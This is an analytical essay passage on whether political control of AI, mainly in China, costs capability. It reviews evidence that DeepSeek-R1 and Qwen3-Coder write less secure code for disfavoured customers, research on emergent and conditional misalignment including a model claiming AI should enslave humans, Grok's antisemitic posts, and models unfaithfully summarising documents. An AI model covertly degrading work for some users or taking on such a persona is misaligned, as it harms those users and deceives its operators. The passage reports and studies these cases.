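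Chance would affect harmless wordings as often as political ones, so a full list of the 121 results would help a lot in judging whether chance explains the differences, but the company published only a few. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that the company picked the worst ones and assumes that the figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong and other customers in Tibet were less bad.

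The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives figures that CrowdStrike had released two months earlier through the *Washington Post*. When the prompt named no group or place, 22.8 percent of R1's code for an industrial control system was flawed. If both sets of figures come from the same tests, adding "based in Tibet" raised the rate by only 4.4 points, and the rest of the increase came from the words "industrial control system".

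The same article reports that the rate was 42.1 percent when the system was for Islamic State, and that R1 refused 61 percent of such requests. China bans Islamic State, but developers in other countries also train models not to help terrorists. R1 may therefore write worse code for any customer that its training presents as bad, in which case Chinese politics would determine only which customers are presented that way.

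It would help to know how other models react to the same words. CrowdStrike gave the full set of wordings to several Western models, but published their rates of vulnerable code only for the plain wording. Other research gives mixed hints:

- *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026) found that putting pressure on a model in the request led to less correct code with more security warnings, so irrelevant words can do harm without any politics.
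- *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the user's demographic identity and found no systematic pattern in the security of code from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B or Google's Gemini 2.5.

An outside attempt to repeat the R1 result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes testing two of the political wordings and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. AI judges found no noticeable difference, whether they used the 1-to-5 scale or answered yes-or-no questions. An automatic code scanner also found no noticeable difference on 282 samples from another security test. R1 solved ordinary programming problems normally, even with strongly anti-party instructions.

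This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per wording, a test would usually miss a rise of 8 percentage points. The judge also rated about 85 percent of the code vulnerable even when the prompt had no political words, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz adds that CrowdStrike left out many details of its study design and that the replicators had no security background.

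### Tests of later models

In May 2026 the American defence contractor Booz Allen ran a similar test on five newer models, reported in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). It compared the plain wording with wording that said the code was for a US federal agency. The vulnerability score rose by 130 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20 percent for MiniMax M2.5 and 5 percent for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It did not change for Kimi K2.5, and it fell by 18 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model. The small change for V4-Pro doesn't show that DeepSeek's problem has faded, because an American agency is a different kind of customer from a Tibetan one. The test also included Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but the published comparison covers only the agency.

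The samples were also small. Booz Allen carried out 3,389 runs but could score only 1,016 because of refusals. Across five models and 27 wordings, that averages seven or eight scored results per combination, although the researchers repeated key tests up to 15 times. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) shows how misleading small samples can be. In its tests of political refusals, Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to treat sensitive Chinese subjects differently by 88 percentage points with 8 prompts, but the gap shrank to 9 points with 32. A DeepSeek model's gap went from 75 points to −3.

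Booz Allen, which sells security work to the American government, used the report to call for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. It acknowledges having no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately. Fox News asked two outside researchers about the report. Lukasz Olejnik said there was too little evidence to verify its causal claims or extend them to Chinese models in general. Lennart Heim found the report credible, but thought deliberate sabotage "pretty implausible" and the difference "probably not that large in practice".

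Hirundo, the company that reported the gaps in Qwen3-Coder, made the most careful measurement of the code itself. It had the model build the same web service, which stores users' private secrets, 190 times for each of several customers, then attacked the finished applications rather than asking an AI judge to assess them (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*). According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, at least one attack succeeded against 70 percent of the applications for a US defence contractor and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the applications for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third for a neutral customer.

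Hirundo then trained the model to forget its political alignment, and these gaps were no longer statistically significant. The modified model did about as well as the original on ten other programming tasks. Luria says this proves that the alignment caused the problem, but any retraining might change a gap of this size. Hirundo would also need to test a copy retrained for just as long on something unrelated to politics. The modified model still had one significant gap, between the US contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo had also chosen this task because it showed the clearest gap of the 11 tasks in a small trial. The company sells the service that removes the alignment.

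These studies don't replicate one another very well. Tom's Hardware reports that R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers, while Qwen3-Coder wrote some of its least secure code for them. This difference makes a shared Chinese policy of sabotage unlikely, and the description "worse code for Beijing's opponents" may oversimplify several different quirks.

### Could political training have caused it?

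CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in many other ways.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that training a model to misbehave in one narrow task can make it misbehave in unrelated ones. They trained models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. In conversations unrelated to programming, GPT-4o then sometimes gave malicious advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) puts the rate of such answers at about 20 percent, up from zero before the training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code had no such effect, and neither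 did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The effect therefore seemed to depend on the meaning of the examples as well as the code in them. One common interpretation is that the model learns to play a generally malicious character, the sort who would secretly write insecure code.

R1 isn't generally malicious, so a version of the effect that appears only in certain contexts fits it better than the original. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions and did as well as before on a test of truthfulness. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. They also trained GPT-4o on normal, helpful conversations mixed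 with insecure code, which made up 20 percent of the data. This model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, but to 22.3 percent when it had to format its answers as Python code. They also found that the "educational" examples did cause misalignment in GPT-4.1 if the questions resembled the training data.

A developer could therefore train a model on mostly harmless data, see normal results on every standard test, and still release one that misbehaves when a particular subject comes up. This matches the pattern CrowdStrike reported.

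In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers. These are closer to an official line than poison or insecure code, which political training doesn't usually contain. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent after training on slightly wrong answers to more than 60 percent after training on the most absurd ones. General ability hardly changed.

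They then taught the model false versions of 12 recent news events, using two sets of examples. One set came from instructions to assert the false version and never admit it was false. The other described a coherent world in which that version was true. For 11 of the 12 events, the coherent story caused less misalignment. Across the events, misalignment was greatest in the models that still internally rated the true version as more likely.

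A model trained on accounts of the Tiananmen massacre and then trained to deny it resembles the first set. This method preserves most of the model's knowledge, but it may also make the model less trustworthy in unrelated tasks. A censor could instead use a model trained only on the official history, which might be safer but would give worse answers about China.

Still, CrowdStrike's explanation, emergent misalignment, is a conjecture, because nobody in these studies trained a model on political censorship and then measured the security of its code. DeepSeek hasn't published its political training data, which may consist mainly of refusals rather than false statements. The experiments also detected misalignment mostly from malicious or deceptive answers in conversation. One of R1's bad answers, for a financial institution in Tibet, wasn't valid code in the requested language, which looks more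 like incompetence than malice.

There are also simpler explanations than emergent misalignment. Tom's Hardware mentions that a model may have seen far more good programming material from the United States than from Tibet. R1 might also have come close to refusing and produced a worse answer as a result. CrowdStrike itself describes R1 as having learned to associate certain names with negative qualities, which doesn't require emergent misalignment. A direct test would train one copy of an ordinary model on official answers about Tibet and another on the same number of neutral answers, then give both the same coding tasks with and without the word "Tibet".

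### Deleted chats and failed errands

Filters also cause spillovers, and these are easier to explain. In Truex's interview, Jennifer Pan describes asking DeepSeek about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall for relatives visiting China. When the conversation reached something connected with Mao Zedong, the whole chat disappeared, including the ticket prices and opening times Pan wanted. Molly Roberts's trouble using DeepSeek on Chinese legal documents is similar but more serious, because politics is harder to avoid in law than in travel planning. Pan says nobody knows how common such interruptions are.

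These failures can be worse when an AI agent acts for the user. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested an agent that ran on Kimi K2.5 through Moonshot's own service. When the agent's work involved a headline about the jailing of Jimmy Lai, a Hong Kong newspaper owner, or research on censorship in language models, the service repeatedly cut off the answer with the message "unknown error". A person whose chat is cut off can guess the reason and try another website, but an agent halfway through a long job may leave part of it undone.

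Models without a political censor also show some failures of this kind. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents whose main claim was either true or false. A summary should report what the document says in both cases. Every model tested was less faithful to the documents with false claims, and the gap was largest for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 32.3 percentage points. Training the American open model Tulu-3 70B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised from 6 to 47 percent the share of dangerous or prejudiced claims that its summaries silently reversed. So when a Chinese model alters a document on a sensitive subject, political control may be only part of the cause.

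### Grok in July 2025

Political steering can go wrong in a democracy too. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler in replies to users. xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed instructions that had been live for about 16 hours, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The instructions had also made Grok more likely to echo extremist posts by other users.

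xAI presumably wanted a blunter chatbot, and a few sentences of instruction produced something much worse. In November, Grok was insisting that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ, as Uren reports. Uren concludes that imposing an ideology on a model has unexpected results. However, both episodes concern what Grok said about people and politics, and neither gives any evidence that it became worse at mathematics or programming. They were also public and embarrassing, so xAI had every reason to act quickly, and it could change the July instructions without retraining the model. A missing login check in an exile group's website may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

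### What spillover adds to the average

Suppose that CrowdStrike's figures are right and that 1 percent of coding tasks contain words as harmful as "based in Tibet". The increase in the average failure rate is:

0.01 × 8.2 = 0.082 percentage points

Out of 100,000 tasks, R1 would write vulnerable code in 19,082 instead of 19,000. With the smaller rise of 4.4 points, there would be 44 extra failures instead of 82. No benchmark would detect either difference, and a company choosing a model would reasonably ignore it.

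But all 82 extra failures fall within 1,000 tasks, where the number of vulnerable programs rises from 190 to 272. A developer who works only for a Tibetan organisation would face the full 8.2-point increase, and one who works for Falun Gong would also have 45 percent of requests refused. The share of affected tasks may grow as agents take over more programming. Heim told Fox News that an agent reads the existing code, which often includes the name of the company or agency that owns it, so the user wouldn't have to mention the customer.

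The affected users also include the regime's own organizations. A Chinese state electricity company in Lhasa, the capital of Tibet, could accurately describe its equipment as an industrial control system based in Tibet, and nothing in that description would lead R1 to write safer code for the company than for an exile group.

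## What does control over developers and researchers cost?

Governments also control the people who build AI. Some of the resulting losses, such as delayed launches or engineers leaving for jobs in California, don't show up in test scores.

### The price of getting a chatbot approved

To file a chatbot with the CAC, a company needs a safety report of more than 100 pages, a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a large set of test questions, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, far above the official minimum. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party.

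Sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, quoted a ChinaTalk writer posing as a student start-up between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to handle the filing. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days and expected the review to take about four months. Reviews typically take two to five months, and a company that fails and starts again might wait a year to launch.

Alibaba would hardly notice the cost of compliance. The delay matters more, but it holds up launches rather than research, since engineers can train the next model while officials review the current one. DeepSeek has only three registrations but has released many more models, so companies don't seem to have to file again for every version. Delay is harder on a start-up, which needs customers before its money runs out.

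Staff time is harder to estimate. MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, had 385 employees in September 2025, nearly 74 percent of them in research and development, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). That left about 100 people for everything else, so the company can't have had a huge compliance department. But some of its researchers may have spent time on political training, and Chinese companies can buy testing and filtering from specialists. Zhipu told investors that its compliance burden was substantial, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. That warning is weak evidence of the burden's size, because companies selling shares have a legal incentive to mention every risk.

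Officials have softened some of the rules. A 2023 draft would have required all training data to reflect core socialist values, which The Star says would have set Chinese companies back by months. The final version focused on what public services tell their users. In December 2025, officials revived the demand for approved training data in draft rules for companion chatbots. Chen He, who manages data compliance at a Chinese securities firm, predicted that AI companies would collectively object to the draft, according to ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. One of Chen's concerns was how companies would get users' consent to train on their conversations. That is a privacy problem, and a democracy might impose the same burden.

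### What happened when Google disappeared

China blocks Western chatbots and many of the websites that foreign developers use every day. Since 2023 it has also blocked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, although Chinese mirror sites copy much of its content. OpenAI and Anthropic add to the isolation by not offering their models in China. Some Chinese companies may be getting around these barriers. In September 2026 the CAC was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

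The best evidence on what blocking costs comes from Google's search engine, which China cut off on 1 June 2014. Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, studied American patents held by inventors in China. For comparison, Zheng and Wang used similar patents from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, where Google still worked. They estimated the effect as:

effect of the block = change in China − change in the comparison group

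The economic value of inventions from China fell by about 8 percent, or $57,000 each, relative to the others. Scientific databases were still open, so inventors could look up a paper they already knew about. But their patents drew less on unfamiliar technology, which suggests they lost help in finding things outside their own field. The effect was smaller for inventors with many collaborators and larger in fields close to science, which probably include much of AI.

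This design accounts for anything that affected the whole region equally, but not for other changes specific to China. For instance, if less experienced Chinese companies began applying for American patents at about the same time, the average value would have fallen anyway. Zheng and Wang matched patents on characteristics such as their technology to reduce this problem, but they could match only on what the records contained.

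A second study, Hussinger and Palladini's *Information accessibility and knowledge creation*, looks at Google's earlier withdrawal from China. In January 2010 the company decided to stop censoring its Chinese search results, and by the end of June users in mainland China had lost some of its main services. Hussinger and Palladini compared 1,141 economists in China with 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan. They chose economists, who need little equipment, because a fall in their output is more likely to come from poorer access to information.

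Publications by the economists in China fell by 28 percent and citations by 30 percent, with credit for each article divided among its authors. Publications fell by 20 percent for those with foreign co-authors and by 39.5 percent for the quarter who had been cited most. The average loss was small, about 0.08 of an article a year, because most economists publish little.

There are reasons to doubt the 28 percent figure. The drop appeared in the first year, even though economics journals are slow to publish. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that it mostly reflects delays to articles in the last stages of revision. Economists at elite universities lost as much as everyone else, which is odd if access was the cause, because those universities might have had approved ways around the block. The study also excluded anyone who moved between countries or who didn't publish both before and after 2010.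 The effect faded over time, as one would expect if people found substitutes.

Both studies suggest that a block aimed at politics can also harm nonpolitical work, by hindering the people who do it rather than by changing a model's weights. Neither percentage applies directly to AI, because AI researchers now find much of their material on preprint and code-sharing sites that China mostly leaves open, and they can ask a domestic chatbot to search on their behalf.

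### Travel limits protect secrets more than doctrine

In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Some had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. InternetUA reports that by September the government had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed permission.

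New exit rules that took effect that month allow the government to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, say that a person's occupation or employer alone does not justify a ban. The reported approval system therefore seems to go further than the published rules. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian said the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

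The travel limits appear to be meant to keep technology in China. Officials became more worried about losing it after Meta bought Manus, an AI company founded in China, for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later made Meta undo. An engineer who believes every word of party doctrine would face the same limits. Democracies restrict people for similar reasons, as the United States did with the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen. So most of the harm from the travel limits comes from the pursuit of secrecy, and China might well accept that harm even if it did not care what chatbots said about Tiananmen Square. The limits can still encourage political obedience, because an employee whose family needs permission to travel has a reason to avoid offending anyone.

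In the short term, these travel limits may help Chinese AI by stopping experienced people from leaving. The harm is likely to come later. Researchers who can't attend foreign conferences may lose collaborators, and Chinese scientists' citations fell when the China Initiative made it harder to work with Americans. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* suggests that the limits could make specialists harder to keep. Talented students who expect to lose the right to travel once they become important have a reason to emigrate first.

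### The party inside the company

Party organisations are closer to ideological control. Party rules call for one in any workplace with at least three party members. According to MacroPolo, a research group on China's economy, some barely affect business decisions, while others have real authority, mostly at state-owned enterprises and strategically important private firms. There is little public evidence of party committees telling AI engineers how to train a model.

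*PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026) argues that private Chinese companies increasingly adopt the state's goals before anyone orders them to, because the state controls computing infrastructure and subsidies. This could make their AI less capable by putting good engineers to work on the wrong thing. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that repeated technical failures had delayed the model. The officials wanted independence from American suppliers, not ideological conformity, but a company that felt freer to refuse might have lost less time.

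China's campaign against its technology companies from 2020 to 2022 was much harsher. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. The next year they fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. After ChatGPT appeared, the government turned to economic stimulus and flexible regulation to help Chinese companies catch up, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

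It is very hard to say how much the campaign harmed Chinese AI. The campaign combined competition law, financial regulation and data security with a demonstration of who was in charge, and covid lockdowns hurt many of the same companies. China's lack of a ChatGPT equivalent in 2022 doesn't show that the campaign held it back, because Google hadn't released one either.

### Academic freedom and patents

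A much broader study found a large loss. *Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) compared 157 countries from 1900 to 2015 and estimated that raising a country's academic freedom by one standard deviation increased its patent applications by 41 percent and the later citations of its patents by 29 percent. An earlier article, *Less academic freedom leads to less innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2023), described the link as causal.

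That conclusion is stronger than this kind of data can easily support, because other things usually change along with academic freedom. A coup that brings censorship may also bring capital flight and war, each of which would reduce patenting even if universities stayed free. Causation can also run the other way, since a country that grows rich through invention may acquire a middle class that demands freedom.

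An earlier version by Audretsch and colleagues tried to solve this with instrumental variables. This method requires something that changes academic freedom and affects patents only through that change. Such a thing is hard to find for a whole country. A wave of liberalisation in neighbouring states, for example, might loosen controls on universities at home, but it would probably increase trade too.

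According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024), the researchers also checked whether general freedom in society explained the result, and ruled out the possibility that governments grant academic freedom because innovation is too low. These checks make some explanations less likely, but they don't rule out unmeasured causes or show that an average over 157 countries and more than a century applies to a Chinese AI company.

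China fits the pattern badly. Its patent office has received more applications than any other since 2011, although its universities have little political freedom. Subsidies encouraged many of those applications, so the count overstates how inventive China is. Freer universities might also have produced even more. But China's record shows that money and a large supply of engineers can outweigh any harm from the lack of freedom.

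### Russia's departing programmers

Russia lost technical staff much faster. In December 2022 its digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists had left that year and not returned, roughly a tenth of the workforce of Russian IT companies. He said about 80 percent of them still worked for Russian companies from abroad. A minister has reasons to understate the losses, but an independent count gives a similar figure.

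*Digital traces of brain drain* (Johannes Wachs, 2023) tracked the locations that programmers listed on GitHub, a code-sharing site. By November 2022, 11.1 percent of the Russian developers in the study listed a new country, compared with 2.8 percent of those from similar countries in the region. Another 13.2 percent had hidden their location, compared with 2.4 percent in the comparison group, so the true number who left could be higher. Those who left had been more active and better connected than those who stayed, so a headcount alone would understate the loss.

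Academic researchers are harder to count. In early 2024 the exiled Russian newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated that at least 2,500 had left Russia since the invasion of Ukraine. The estimate is based on profiles in ORCID, an international register of researchers, and is probably an undercount because many scientists don't keep their profiles up to date.

Russians were fleeing conscription as well as political repression, and sanctions made it hard to work for foreign clients or get paid from abroad. A regime that censored chatbots but stayed at peace would probably lose far fewer people. Still, the Russian case shows how quickly mobile workers can leave once a government frightens them, which helps explain why China is collecting passports before a similar exodus begins.

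### Money, graduates and returning researchers

China rewards its AI developers generously for their obedience. Many local governments give rewards or cheap computing, sometimes worth millions of yuan, to companies whose products have passed the CAC's review, according to ChinaTalk. This support can easily exceed a qualifying company's cost of filing, though small firms can't rely on getting it. State investors supply capital, computing power and data, according to the state newspaper China Daily. WireScreen (2026), which sells data on Chinese companies, traced 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company to 18 government bodies, none of which is listed as a direct shareholder.

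The Global AI Talent Tracker found that in 2022, 47 percent of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. The share working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent over the same period. Political control tightened during those years but did not stop Chinese AI research from growing. Many researchers who began in China still worked elsewhere, though, and the data don't show how many wanted freedom rather than higher pay or better laboratories.

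In 2025 Stanford's Hoover Institution studied about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Those researchers are used to political limits on information and speech, which may make them less likely to leave. About a quarter of the 200 had spent time at American institutions, and they contributed to DeepSeek even though they knew from experience what they were giving up.

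Subsidies can hide the losses that control causes without removing them. Still, a regime with enough money and graduates can lose some talent and build very capable systems.

### When elected governments apply pressure

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires American agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that harms accuracy. Its leading example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. If the government cancels a contract because a model breaks the rules, the supplier may have to pay for the model's removal.

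The order is much narrower than China's rules. It covers only the models the government buys, so companies can still sell other models to the public. Suppliers can meet part of it by disclosing the instructions and specifications behind a model, without handing over the weights. In its December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office mostly asks for documents that large developers already produce, such as usage policies and model descriptions. It also asks for a way for users to report biased answers.

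Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the order's effect on capability, and any effect is probably small because developers can satisfy a paperwork requirement without retraining anything. The risk is that officials have to interpret the word "neutral". A company that depends on government contracts might train its model to avoid whatever annoys the current administration, just as Chinese companies guess at what the CAC wants. A separate model for government customers would limit the damage but cost money to maintain.

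Elected governments can also pressure researchers directly. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration suspended hundreds of research grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, accusing the university of tolerating antisemitism. The mathematician Terence Tao was among those who lost funding. In August a federal judge ordered the National Science Foundation to restore its grants. In March 2024 India's government told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models, a week after a minister had objected to output from Google's Gemini about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Companies and investors protested, and the government dropped the requirement two weeks later.

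## How much of the gap between countries' AI can political control explain?

Chinese models are the most capable built under strict political control, but they still trail the best American ones. That gap is a rough upper limit on how much political control has reduced their capability, because the gap also reflects everything else that holds Chinese developers back, such as a shortage of advanced chips.

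### The gap at the end of 2026

The newest estimate is that the best open-weight model trails the best model overall by about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models from different dates using an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

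Other measurements from 2026 give longer lags. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 using an index from Artificial Analysis and another from the research organisation Epoch AI.

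| Source | Chinese model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis' index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that China narrowed the gap by five months during the year. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

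The measured gap depends heavily on whether developers could have seen the test questions. In October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index so that 60 percent of it came from private questions or hidden answers. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, widened from 3 points to 12. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Open models may be better tuned to well-known tests than to unfamiliar work. Exaggeration by Chinese companies doesn't seem to be the reason, since SPAR (2026) found that developers' own scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries.

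### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI treats models like pupils who have sat the same exams. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, choosing the values that best predict which models solved which tasks. The chance of success then depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty:

odds of success = chance of solving the task ÷ chance of failing it

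An extra 200 points of ability triples a model's odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 200 points better has odds of 3 to 1, so it solves the task 75 percent of the time.

V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro was closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind.

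The gap varied widely between tests. V4 Pro came within 3 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests. But it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, and 46 percent to 79 on a set of abstract puzzles.

CAISI weights five fields equally, so those puzzles count as much as all of its software tests together. Different weights would give a different lag. The results for GLM-5.2 don't include the puzzles, which may partly explain why it looked closer to the frontier, although it was also a newer model. Outsiders can't check the private tests, and CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China. But it committed to its tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

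CAISI's work on Kimi K3 covers only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of them. The two institutes call these results preliminary.

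The largest gaps are in hacking, long programming jobs and abstract puzzles, which have no obvious connection to the Communist Party. Political control could still be a cause, because damage to weights that a model uses for many tasks could show up in any of them. But to explain these gaps, the damage would have to leave mathematical ability almost intact.

### Chips, money and American answers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. Ahmed blames export controls, China's immature chip industry and an American crackdown on copying from American models, and does not list censorship as a cause.

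The difference in training compute is large. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It estimates that GPT-5, released three months earlier, took about 16 times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi scored 145 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150.

Comparing models trained with similar amounts of computing is more informative. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 trained with about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and 11 days later OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B, trained with 4.9 × 10²⁴. Alibaba's model scored 145 on Epoch's index and OpenAI's scored 140. If political control severely damaged a model's general abilities, the Chinese model should have scored lower. But this is only one pair, and the margins of error overlap slightly. OpenAI's model was also fairly small, and Alibaba may have learned from other companies'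 models.

Money differs even more. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026). These figures overstate the difference because they leave out the Chinese state's money. Talent probably explains less of the gap than it once did, since the same article reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

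Chinese developers can also reduce their lag by training their models on American models' answers, which is known as distillation, and by seeing which methods have already worked. scaling01 notes that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index since the autumn of 2025, despite their developers having less computing power and money. One possible reason is distillation, and another is that the index tests skills that are easy to train for. According to 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, finds it "surprising" that closed models haven't pulled further ahead given their advantage in computing power.

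In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that the model is about six months behind overall, but closer in post-training and further behind in pretraining. Pretraining is the stage that depends most on chips, while Chinese companies do much of their political training during post-training. If he is right, this suggests that chips explain more of the gap than political control does. But distillation mostly helps with post-training, so it could be hiding some of the damage from political training.

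### Lagging without Chinese censorship

France's Mistral has also fallen behind, though it works under no rules like China's. Mistral says it trained Mistral Large 4, released in preview in October 2026, on 3,800 Nvidia chips. 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) reports that the training took about two months and that the company had just raised €3 billion.

Independent tests ranked Mistral Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China, but behind open models from four Chinese companies (Downing, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, 2026). It scored 38 on Artificial Analysis' old index and 25 on the new one, according to an AI-written news summary (Le Fil IA, *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 32 (杨, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence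 Index v5 基准上线*, 2026). Mistral's own evidence is more favorable. In a blind comparison it ran with the company Surge AI, professional annotators rated Large 4's code slightly above Kimi K3's.

Mistral might have lagged because it had few chips, but Amazon lagged despite having huge amounts of money and computing power. On 1 December it published the weights of Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open-weight model. Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier, nearly three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at the same stage. Meta, which also has huge resources, was well over a year behind in early 2026. A company can evidently fall half a year or more behind because of poor decisions, a late start or different priorities, even in a country that doesn't require its chatbot to uphold socialist values.

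These cases show that a lag as long as China's doesn't need a political explanation, but political control may still have slowed China's AI developers. Without it, Moonshot might have overtaken Anthropic by now.

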